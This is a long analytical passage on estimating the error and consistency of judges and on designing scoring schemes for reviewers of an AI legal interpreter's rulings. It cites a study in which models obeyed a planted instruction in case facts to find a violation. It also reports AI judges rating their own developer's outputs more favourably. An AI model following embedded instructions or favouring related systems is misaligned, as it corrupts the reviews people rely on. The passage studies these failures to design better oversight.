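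In many courts a single judge hears each case, so nobody knows what a second judge would have done. But if the court assigns cases at random, an outsider can compare how often each judge favours a particular side. Fischman illustrates this with the US Supreme Court, where Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction in 29% of cases and Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 62% in the 2000 to 2009 terms.

Suppose those two rates were all we knew. The justices would disagree least if Ginsburg voted liberal in every case where Thomas did. They would then differ only in the remaining 62 − 29 = 33% of cases. They would disagree most if their liberal votes never fell in the same case, which gives 29 + 62 = 91%. In general, if two judges favour one side at rates p and q, their inconsistency must lie between

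|p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

Justices Ginsburg and Thomas sat on the same cases, so Fischman could look up how often they disagreed, which was 41% of the time. Ginsburg voted liberal and Thomas did not in 37% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4%.

Similar rates do not show that reviewers agree. Two reviewers who each report departures in 22% of the same rulings might disagree on none of them or on as many as 44%. If the association sent each ruling to only one reviewer, it could not measure that disagreement.

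Agreement does not show that judges are right either, and a court can become less consistent as it becomes more accurate. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who are perfectly consistent because they decide every case wrongly in the same way. If a third judge joins them and decides every case correctly, the average error rate falls from 100% to 67%, but average inconsistency rises from zero to 67% because two of the three possible pairs now always disagree.

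Fischman can draw conclusions about error only by considering it together with indeterminacy. Suppose the law required a liberal result in 35% of the Supreme Court's cases and left the result open in another 20%. A justice who never erred would vote liberal in all of the first group and any share of the second, so her liberal rate would be between 35% and 55%. Thomas voted liberal in 29% of cases, so he would have been wrong in at least 6%. Ginsburg voted liberal in 62%, so she would have been wrong in at least 7%. Their average error rate would be at least 6.5%.

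Nobody knows the true value of the 35% figure, so Fischman tries every possible value and keeps the lowest average error. For the two justices, this minimum is still 6.5% if the law leaves 20% of cases open. It rises to 16.5% if every case has one correct result, and falls to zero only if the law leaves at least 33% of cases open. The minimum error rates form a curve when plotted against the level of indeterminacy, and any combination of error and indeterminacy below that curve is impossible.

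The complete voting record raises the minimum possible error rate but does not remove the uncertainty. If every case had one correct result, exactly one of the two justices was wrong in each of the 41% of cases where they disagreed, so their average error rate across all cases was at least 20.5%. In the other 59%, they were either both right or both wrong. The same votes are consistent with an average error rate as high as 79.5%, which would result if they were wrong every time they agreed.

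Fischman applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants that the New York Immigration Court decided in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, the share of successful claims ranged from 2% to 89%. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on between 29% and 52% of cases. If every claim had a single correct result, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If the law left a fifth of the claims open, at least 10% were wrong. Every decision could have been correct only if at least 84% of claims had no single correct result. Fischman notes that the allowance for sampling error in this draft of the paper still needs correcting, but expects little change.

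These errors include mistakes of fact, since asylum judges also have to decide whether to believe an applicant's story. Within the limits of the curve, how much to attribute to error and how much to indeterminacy depends on one's theory of law. Someone who agrees with Dworkin that every case has a right answer must accept that at least a fifth of the decisions were wrong, while someone who thinks law is just what judges decide must accept that the law left the outcome of most claims open. Fischman mentions that an observer could narrow the range by assuming that a result is correct whenever nearly all judges would reach it. That assumption fits the view that practice makes law, but it rules out the possibility that a court's judges are all wrong.

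### From agreement to a figure for accuracy

Researchers have nevertheless tried to estimate how often courts are right. In *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837), the French mathematician Poisson used government statistics on about 7,000 accused people a year between 1825 and 1833. Until 1831, seven of twelve jurors were enough to convict, although judges had to review convictions by seven votes to five. Juries convicted 61% of the accused, including 7% by seven votes to five.

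These two percentages are enough to estimate two unknowns, the share of accused people who should be convicted and the chance that a juror votes correctly. In *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements, principalement en matière criminelle*, an 1835 note that preceded the book, Poisson put the first at 64% and the second at just under 75%. These estimates reproduce both percentages. If jurors are right 75% of the time and err independently, at least seven will vote to convict 94.6% of those who should be convicted and 1.4% of the others, which comes to 61% of all the accused. Under the same assumptions, 7% of cases end in a seven-to-five conviction. Poisson concluded that only 10 or 11 people a year in all of France remained wrongly convicted after judges had reviewed the seven-to-five verdicts.

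The figures fit equally well if 36% of the accused should be convicted and jurors are right 25% of the time. This is the same mirror-image problem as in the latent-truth models. Poisson excluded the second solution by assuming that a person who reached trial, after an investigation and formal accusation, was more likely guilty than not.

The estimate also depends on jurors making independent errors. According to Oscar Sheynin, who translated the book, Poisson never mentioned that one juror's decision might depend on another's. Twelve people who hear the same misleading witness can easily make the same mistake, and the true number of wrongful convictions could then be far higher. When France began to require eight votes in 1831, the conviction rate fell to 54%, matching what Poisson calculated from the earlier votes. This match shows that juries kept voting in the same pattern, but it doesn't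 show whether they were right.

Poisson suggested replacing "guilty" with "convictable", meaning that the case against the accused was strong enough to make conviction necessary for public safety. Jurors could therefore err by misjudging the evidence or by requiring too much or too little of it. The correct standard of proof is partly a matter of law and public policy, so even in a criminal trial the hidden variable depends on more than who did what.

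Spencer (2007), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used judges as a second opinion on jury verdicts. In 290 American criminal trials from 2000 and 2001, researchers asked the judge how he or she would have decided without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of cases, compared with 80% in a study of more than 3,500 trials in the 1950s. Given how often judges and juries convicted, chance alone would have produced 62% agreement in both studies.

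If judge and jury are equally accurate and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is their accuracy. An agreement rate of 77% then gives an accuracy of 87%, and 80% gives 89%. An accuracy of 13% would also produce 77% agreement, but Spencer assumes the higher figure.

Spencer presents 87% and 89% as probable upper limits. If judges are on average more accurate than juries, or if the two tend to make the same mistakes, the jury's true accuracy is lower. For example, if shared mistakes and similar difficulties added 6.5 percentage points to the agreement rate in the recent trials, juries were right only 82% of the time. Using agreement to estimate an upper limit is sensible because the most likely violations of the assumptions all make the estimate too high. But agreement cannot provide a lower limit, and the trials were not a representative sample.

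To separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, Spencer used a latent-truth model that included judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence. He estimated that about 10% of convicted defendants should have been acquitted, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The model assumes that, given the correct verdict and these ratings, the judge's decision and the jury's are independent. Spencer admits that strong but misleading evidence would violate this assumption. It is also unclear whether the model's "correct verdict" is the one the evidence justified or the one an observer who knew everything would reach. If the evidence against a guilty man is weak, for example, it justifies an acquittal, but an observer who knew everything would convict him.

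*The Value of Information in the Court* (Iaryczower and Shum, 2012) applies a similar idea to legal interpretation, using US Supreme Court votes from 1953 to 2008 in cases with nine voting justices. In their model, the law favours either the plaintiff or the defendant, but nobody observes which. Each justice receives an imperfect signal about this and votes for the plaintiff if the signal is strong enough to overcome her bias. The model estimates how well informed and how biased each justice is.

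They estimate that in 44% of cases, a justice's own assessment led her to vote differently than she would have on her initial leanings alone. For a common type of basic rights case, they estimate that the majority ruled against the true meaning of the law less than 2% of the time for most of the period after the early 1970s. Before that, the rate was usually between 2% and 6%, and it exceeded 10% under some line-ups of justices.

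An error rate below 2% is surprisingly low for a court that was divided in 60% of its basic rights cases. The estimate can be this low because Iaryczower and Shum assume that the justices' votes are independent once the law's answer and the recorded features of the case are fixed. If nine people with independent errors are each right 80% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2% of the time. To identify which of the model's two legal answers favours the plaintiff, they also assume that every justice is at least as likely to vote for the plaintiff when the law favours the plaintiff as when it does not.

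With these assumptions, the model can treat anything else that moves the justices' votes together as information about the law, whether it is the law itself, a persuasive advocate, or a mistaken doctrine that most of the justices learned as students. Iaryczower and Shum acknowledge that their method might seem to penalise "maverick" justices, because it rates justices as poorly informed when their votes vary and they are often in the minority. They therefore allow for differences between cases and between justices, such as the subject of the dispute and a justice's judicial experience. That makes the comparison fairer, but a justice who correctly rejected a popular misreading would still look poorly informed.

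The justices also discuss cases before they decide. Iaryczower and Shum reasoned that if the justices shared all their information, only their biases would separate them, so two justices who disagreed about similar cases should always disagree in the same direction. The votes often contradicted this. In one group of 41 similar basic rights cases, 68 of the 72 ordered pairs of justices violated the pattern. This is good evidence that the justices did not share everything. But they could have shared a great deal and still voted this way, and the estimate of their accuracy requires that their errors were independent.

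Spencer proposes checking the model's verdicts without relying on agreement, by reading a sample of cases individually and comparing the verdicts with transcripts and interviews. For a criminal trial, new evidence such as a DNA test occasionally shows who was right. Such evidence rarely exists for a disputed clause, so whoever rereads the cases needs a theory of what makes a reading correct.

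## Scoring the reviewers of an AI legal interpreter

The association could combine several of these methods into one review scheme. Once the AI interpreter has issued its rulings, the association draws some at random and mixes in a few anchor cases, whose correct verdicts it already knows. An expert might make an anchor case by altering a faithful ruling so that it departs from the charter. Each reviewer works alone and files her finding ("faithful" or "departure"), the words of the charter she relied on, and a forecast of the percentage of her colleagues who will report a departure. *Venire* (2024) used a similar form for online moderation. Raters decided whether a comment broke a rule, then earned 10 cents if they correctly predicted whether six other raters would largely agree about it.

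The association calculates two scores for each reviewer. The first, from Dasgupta and Ghosh, is the rate at which her answers match her peers' on the same ruling minus the rate at which they match on different rulings. The second is the share of anchor cases she gets right.

These scores could be used to set a reviewer's pay, to weight her vote in the verdict, or to decide whether to remove her from the panel. Luck evens out over many payments, but a reviewer removed because of bad luck has no later rulings in which to make up for it.

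### How much a reviewer learns from reading

The scheme needs reviewers whose findings depend on what is in the ruling. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment with 51 practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks. For each task, a language model wrote documents to an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" standard. Lawyers who compared two documents side by side picked the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time. When they graded each document against an expert checklist, the one written to the higher standard scored higher only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), and grading took more than twice as long. In the side-by-side comparisons, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time.

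So lawyers' signals are informative but weak. These documents differed in depth and polish, and a departure from a text may be easier or harder to spot than those differences. If the gap between the panel's detection rate and its false alarm rate were 30 percentage points instead of 60, an honest reviewer's expected score would fall by three quarters, from 0.115 to 0.029. Two honest reviewers would then have to share several hundred rulings, instead of about 50, before the association could distinguish their score from chance. The advantage of side-by-side comparison is also a reason to ask reviewers to rank rulings, as in the ordinal scheme described earlier.

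How much reviewers can learn also depends on the clause. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure a rule's ambiguity by the entropy of reasonable interpreters' findings. With two possible findings, entropy is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 bit when they split evenly. They turned the principles in an AI developer's published constitution into 56 rules and asked five language models whether real chatbot responses complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

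Disagreement on a single ruling can come from ambiguity or from error. A 70–30 split, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits, could come from two schools of interpretation of those sizes or from independent mistakes by the original charter panel on an unfaithful ruling. The association can tell these apart only by comparing several rulings under the same clause. If the same people are always in the minority, they probably read the clause differently, whereas independent mistakes would put different people in the minority each time.

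### How stable AI reviewers are

An AI reviewer whose finding changes with the wording of the question adds noise. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models 138 disputes about insurance contracts and phrased each question in nine ways, such as by reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the model disagreed that the claim was covered. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only 9 produced the same verdict under all nine phrasings. The best model, GPT-4, could predict the majority view of ordinary readers 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

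Those models were already old at the time, and none reasoned before answering. Newer models do better. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded moral questions. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) found that rewording a legal question changed 14% to 23% of five smaller models' verdicts. Frontier models are probably much more consistent than the early tests suggest, though ten pairs of moral questions are weak evidence about legal readings.

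Recent models still show a different kind of instability, in which their verdict on a rule can change when they are given other rules too. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six models whether chatbot conversations broke any of 57 rules based on OpenAI's model specification. They asked about each rule separately, then about the whole list at once. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the full list.

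The two procedures gave conflicting verdicts on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Part of that increase is expected, because a longer list offers more chances for at least one rule to cause a conflict. But that does not explain why the models were almost always more lenient when they saw the full list. Requiring them to go through every rule made three of the six models more consistent and two less consistent.

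Lawyers also read clauses in the light of the whole text, so the lenient verdict may sometimes be better. Two AI reviewers could disagree only because one received the whole charter and the other a single clause. The association should therefore set the wording and materials in advance, and resubmit some rulings in a different form to see which reviewers change their findings.

### The interpreter's reasons as a shared shortcut

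The AI interpreter publishes reasons with each ruling, and a reviewer can skim them much faster than she can check the charter. Suppose the reasons sound hesitant in 22% of both faithful and unfaithful rulings. If every reviewer reports a departure when the reasons sound hesitant, they all score higher than honest readers would, just as they would if they all judged rulings by length.

Reviewers could do this without planning to. In *JudgmentBench*, the better documents also tended to be longer, so a panel that relied on length would have looked fairly competent. When Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge pairs in which the weaker document was instead the longer one, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for better work, beyond chance, was associated with length. They caution that thorough legal work may need more words.

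AI reviewers may follow the text in front of them even more readily. *Cited but Not Consulted* also gave five models human rights cases whose facts included a fake registry note instructing them to find a violation. The models followed the instruction in 73% to 96% of cases. An AI interpreter's reasons are unlikely to contain such an instruction, but every AI reviewer reads the same reasons, so a confident sentence in them could push all the reviewers in the same direction.

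The association can hide the reasons at first. A reviewer would receive the charter, the facts and the bare ruling, and file her finding. She would then read the reasons and could revise her finding. The association would score her first finding and use her final one for the verdict, so a good argument could still persuade her. This removes the shortcut from the scored finding, though reviewers could instead use the ruling's length, subject or winner.

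### Independence, contact and stakes

Hiding the reasons does not make reviewers' errors independent. People who trained together share doctrines, and copies of one model share nearly everything. Agreement among AI reviewers can therefore make them look more reliable than they are. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had people and models label 90 items in a study of astronomy questions. It measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two frontier models from different developers reached 0.60, while people reached only 0.17 with each other. For comparison, the charter panel's figures give 0.34. One person in the astronomy study agreed with hardly anybody, which may explain some of the gap between models and people. Still, anyone who had checked only whether the models agreed would have been far too confident.

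Models don't always agree closely. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three models from different developers whether responses complied with OpenAI's specification. The models' agreement had a kappa of only 0.42, and much of their disagreement came from reading the same principle differently. A mixed panel of models, like a panel of lawyers, can therefore contain more than one school of interpretation.

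The association can prevent reviewers from conferring about a particular ruling by assigning rulings at random and keeping all reports secret until the round closes. Members of a permanent panel can still learn one another's habits, and would learn them faster if the association published past verdicts.

Random assignment also helps with conflicts of interest, because a member who wants a certain result does not know whom to approach. It would not remove Ben, who is spiteful, from the panel. AI reviewers have no money at stake, but they may favour related systems. In *SpecEval* (2025), two models each rated their own outputs' compliance with their developer's guidelines slightly higher than other judges did. The association can avoid most of this bias by choosing reviewers from developers other than the AI interpreter's.

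### Forecasts and comparable cases

Dasgupta and Ghosh's score does not require reviewers to share a prior, but the forecasts on the form are harder to interpret if they don't. Readers of contracts tend to overestimate how many people share their reading. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson) first reported this bias in experiments with laypeople and judges, and *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger replication.

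This bias can mislead the surprisingly popular rule. Suppose two schools make up 70% and 30% of the panel. If their members forecast these shares correctly, the rule chooses neither school's answer. If everyone instead overestimates her own school's share by 10 percentage points, the larger school forecasts 20% for the smaller one, the smaller school forecasts 40% for itself, and the average forecast is 26% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40%). The smaller school's actual share is 30%, so the rule chooses its answer. When the bias is equal on both sides, the rule always chooses the smaller school's answer, right or wrong, because more reviewers underestimate that school's share than overestimate it. The association should therefore not let the forecasts decide a disputed clause. The forecasts can still help it find disputes it has missed, since reviewers who expect a ruling to divide their colleagues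 often know of one.

The score requires the rulings to look alike before anyone reads them. Suppose half of the rulings concern accounts and 40% of those are unfaithful, while the other half concern elections and are all faithful. Two reviewers who know these rates could call every election ruling faithful and each call a random 40% of the accounts rulings unfaithful. They would agree 76% of the time on the same ruling and 68% of the time on different rulings, so each would earn the difference, 0.08 points, without reading anything. To prevent this, the association can compare different rulings only within the same subject, but then it needs enough rulings on each subject, which it won't have for a clause that comes up twice a year.

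### How removing low scorers makes the panel unanimous

Suppose a clause has two readings, A and B, which lead to opposite findings on every ruling under it. Of the panel's 100 reviewers, 70 hold reading A and 30 hold reading B. All read carefully and report honestly. Each group reports a departure in half of these rulings.

A reviewer who holds A agrees with 70% of the panel on the same ruling and agrees half the time on different rulings, so her score is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. A reviewer who holds B scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The scores don't depend on which reading is correct, so they would be the same even if the charter's founders plainly meant B.

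Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee does not apply here because it assumes that a reviewer who finds a departure will think her peers more likely to find one too. A reviewer who holds B and is familiar with the panel will instead think them less likely to find one.

Now suppose the association removes the ten lowest scorers each year. It replaces them from the legal profession, where 70% also hold A.

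| After | Hold A | Hold B | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that two reviewers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 30 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 58% |
| 1 year | 77 | 23 | +0.27 | −0.27 | 65% |
| 2 years | 84 | 16 | +0.34 | −0.34 | 73% |
| 3 years | 91 | 9 | +0.41 | −0.41 | 84% |
| 4 years | 97 | 3 | +0.47 | −0.47 | 94% |

Each removal makes the remaining holders of B look worse. The last three are that year's recruits, and they will be gone a year later. The association sees agreement climb from 58% to 94% and could easily conclude that its reviewers are improving. If it also screened recruits against the panel's past findings, nobody who held B would get in and the panel would become unanimous.

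In practice, reviewers also judge rulings on which the schools do not differ, which softens the effect. If only a fifth of the rulings are contested and the original panel's figures describe the rest, holders of A score 0.157 and holders of B score 0.077. A reviewer who reads nothing scores zero. An association that removed only people who scored close to zero would therefore keep both schools, at least at first, while one that removed the lowest tenth would first remove the people who don't read, then the holders of B. If the share holding B fell to 3%, their score would drop to 0.023, too low to distinguish from zero with most sets of rulings.

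Using the score to set pay has the same effect, even if no one leaves. At 1,000 euros a point, a holder of B loses 200 euros on an average contested ruling if she is honest and gains 200 if she reports what A implies. Using the score to weight votes instead gives her vote no weight, and a Dawid-Skene model fitted to the contested rulings would even count her report as evidence for the opposite finding. The determinant-based payment squares the correlation between reports, so on contested rulings alone it would pay both schools equally. But if a fifth of the rulings are contested and the rest are ordinary, it also pays holders of B less than half as much as holders of A.

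A Thai bar examination shows the same selection effect with real examiners. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 language models graded 15 answers using the official grading rules and a model answer. Three of the answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive provision, a case the rules do not cover. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 graded in or near the majority's range, and none consistently graded like the stricter examiner.

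Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.76 without the strict one. An exam board could therefore have doubled its measured reliability by dismissing an examiner whose reading the rules allow. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that developers who choose an AI judge for its agreement with a human panel will filter out the minority reading in the same way. Three answers and one dissenter are a small basis for a general claim about AI judges, but the effect on the agreement score doesn't depend on how common such cases are. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) makes the same criticism of data labelling, where high agreement scores require removing the annotators or labels that diverge.

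Sometimes AI reviewers have no majority to side with. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine frontier models turn ten provisions of EU law into logical decision trees, then used software to list the cases on which any two trees gave different results. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that uses biometric data to categorise people by race for law enforcement, and legal commentators are also divided on this. The association could use this method to find cases where readings of the charter conflict before a real dispute arises, and exclude those cases from the reviewers' scores.

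### When the text can never change

In most legal systems, a legislature can correct a panel's wrong reading by amending the text, but the association cannot amend its charter. If the panel becomes unanimous for reading A, later reviewers will learn from its rulings, and a new member who suspects that B was right will find no recent colleague who thought so. If B is correct, the charter will in effect have changed without a vote.

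Collecting more reports would not help. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) analyses instructions that have several possible readings, where the labels available to a learner do not depend on which reading is right. Suppose the two readings of the charter conflict on 20% of rulings. Any verdict on one of those rulings is wrong under one reading or the other, so a decision rule's error rates under the two readings must add up to at least 20%. The rule therefore has an error rate of at least 10% under at least one reading, regardless of the number of rulings. A rule that tosses a coin on the contested rulings and gets all the others right achieves exactly 10%.

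Anahtarci also estimates from unlabelled cases how often a model treats more than one answer as admissible. In the main test, one prompt produced a guaranteed minimum error rate above zero, while a paraphrase produced no such minimum. Each estimate applies to one model with one prompt, so it cannot establish how ambiguous people find the charter.

When a text can be changed, rewording it is a better remedy for ambiguity. He and colleagues had a model reword five of the most disputed rules until simulated interpreters agreed. Rewriting "minimize overall threats to humanity" as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" cut the average entropy from 0.413 to 0.033. Another rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, but the new version only required them not to promote or condone it. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no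 substantial change in meaning, yet a response that doesn't mention torture could satisfy the new version and break the original. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee the interpretation the rule's author intended.

They also tried leaving the rules unchanged and telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading narrowly or broadly. This usually reduced disagreement too, and the association could do the same. But an instruction to read the charter narrowly would settle the dispute over "the accounts" in favour of one school, and the association would need some authority for giving it.

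A more modest option is to let reviewers report that the text supports either reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that a judge who asks a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes that one correct answer exists and that the chatbot can supply it. A form that makes reviewers choose between two readings also assumes that one correct answer exists. The choice of form also affects which reviewers look good. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that when several ratings can be correct, the way researchers collect and combine human ratings changes which AI judge they select.

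### What planted departures can repair

Anchor cases give the association a standard that does not come from the panel. Suppose each reviewer receives ten altered rulings among her ordinary ones and must catch at least five to pass. A reviewer with the panel's 70% detection rate passes 95% of the time. Someone who always says "faithful" catches none, and someone who flags rulings whose reasons sound hesitant catches few if the expert has rewritten the reasons to sound as confident as usual.

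Anchors also help when departures are rare. If only 1% of rulings are unfaithful, adding ten altered rulings to every 50 ordinary ones raises the share of departures to 17.5% and an honest reviewer's expected peer score from 0.007 to 0.104. But the score then mostly reflects who finds the planted departures, which the association can count directly. Since peer payments can also increase the number of trusted checks an organiser needs, a flat fee plus a bonus for anchors seems better. The association can still use the peer score to decide whose work to check more closely.

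| What goes wrong | Peer score | Anchor results |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads nothing or answers at random | Falls to 0 | Poor |
| One reviewer approves every ruling that favours the officers (half of all rulings) | Falls by half | Poor on those rulings |
| The whole panel follows the AI interpreter's reasons | Usually rises | Poor, if the altered rulings have convincing reasons |
| The whole panel shares a mistaken reading | Stays the same or rises | Good, if the expert shares it too |
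| The whole panel's reading drifts slowly | Stays the same | Worsens on old anchors, but not on new ones |

The peer score is good at catching carelessness, random answers and one person's bias. It cannot detect drift because it compares reviewers only with colleagues working at the same time. Suppose the panel first reads "the accounts" as excluding drafts, a few years later as also excluding the notes to the final accounts, and later still as covering only the balance sheet. If all the reviewers change their reading together, they agree as often as before. To notice the change, the association has to keep some anchors from the first year and reuse them unaltered. When reviewers begin to fail them, someone must decide whether the panel has drifted or has learned something that the original expert did not know.

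Good anchors are hard to make because reviewers will learn to spot altered rulings if they differ from the others in length or style. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem when they made documents of known quality: length tracked quality closely, even though an experienced lawyer had reviewed the method. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) instead uses contract questions for which lawyers agree that the aim of interpretation is to find the term the parties would have written, and for which the researchers can identify the correct answer. The association could adapt this by hiding a clause of another organisation's charter and asking reviewers to infer what it provides from the rest. That would test their skill at reading such documents, but not their reading of any disputed clause in the association's own charter.

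Disputed clauses make bad anchors. If the expert holds reading A and plants "departures" that only A's supporters would recognise, supporters of reading B will miss them and lose their seats even faster than under the peer score. The association should use an alteration only if members of both schools agree that it departs from the charter.

An expert can also plant only the departures she recognises. If every lawyer since the founding has misread a clause, the expert will have misread it too, and the panel will appear to read it correctly when checked against her anchors. The association's best chance of discovering such an error is new evidence, such as lost minutes of the founders' meetings. It could then check old rulings to see which reviewers had reported the departure before anyone else recognised it, provided it had kept their reports and had not already removed those reviewers for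 disagreeing.
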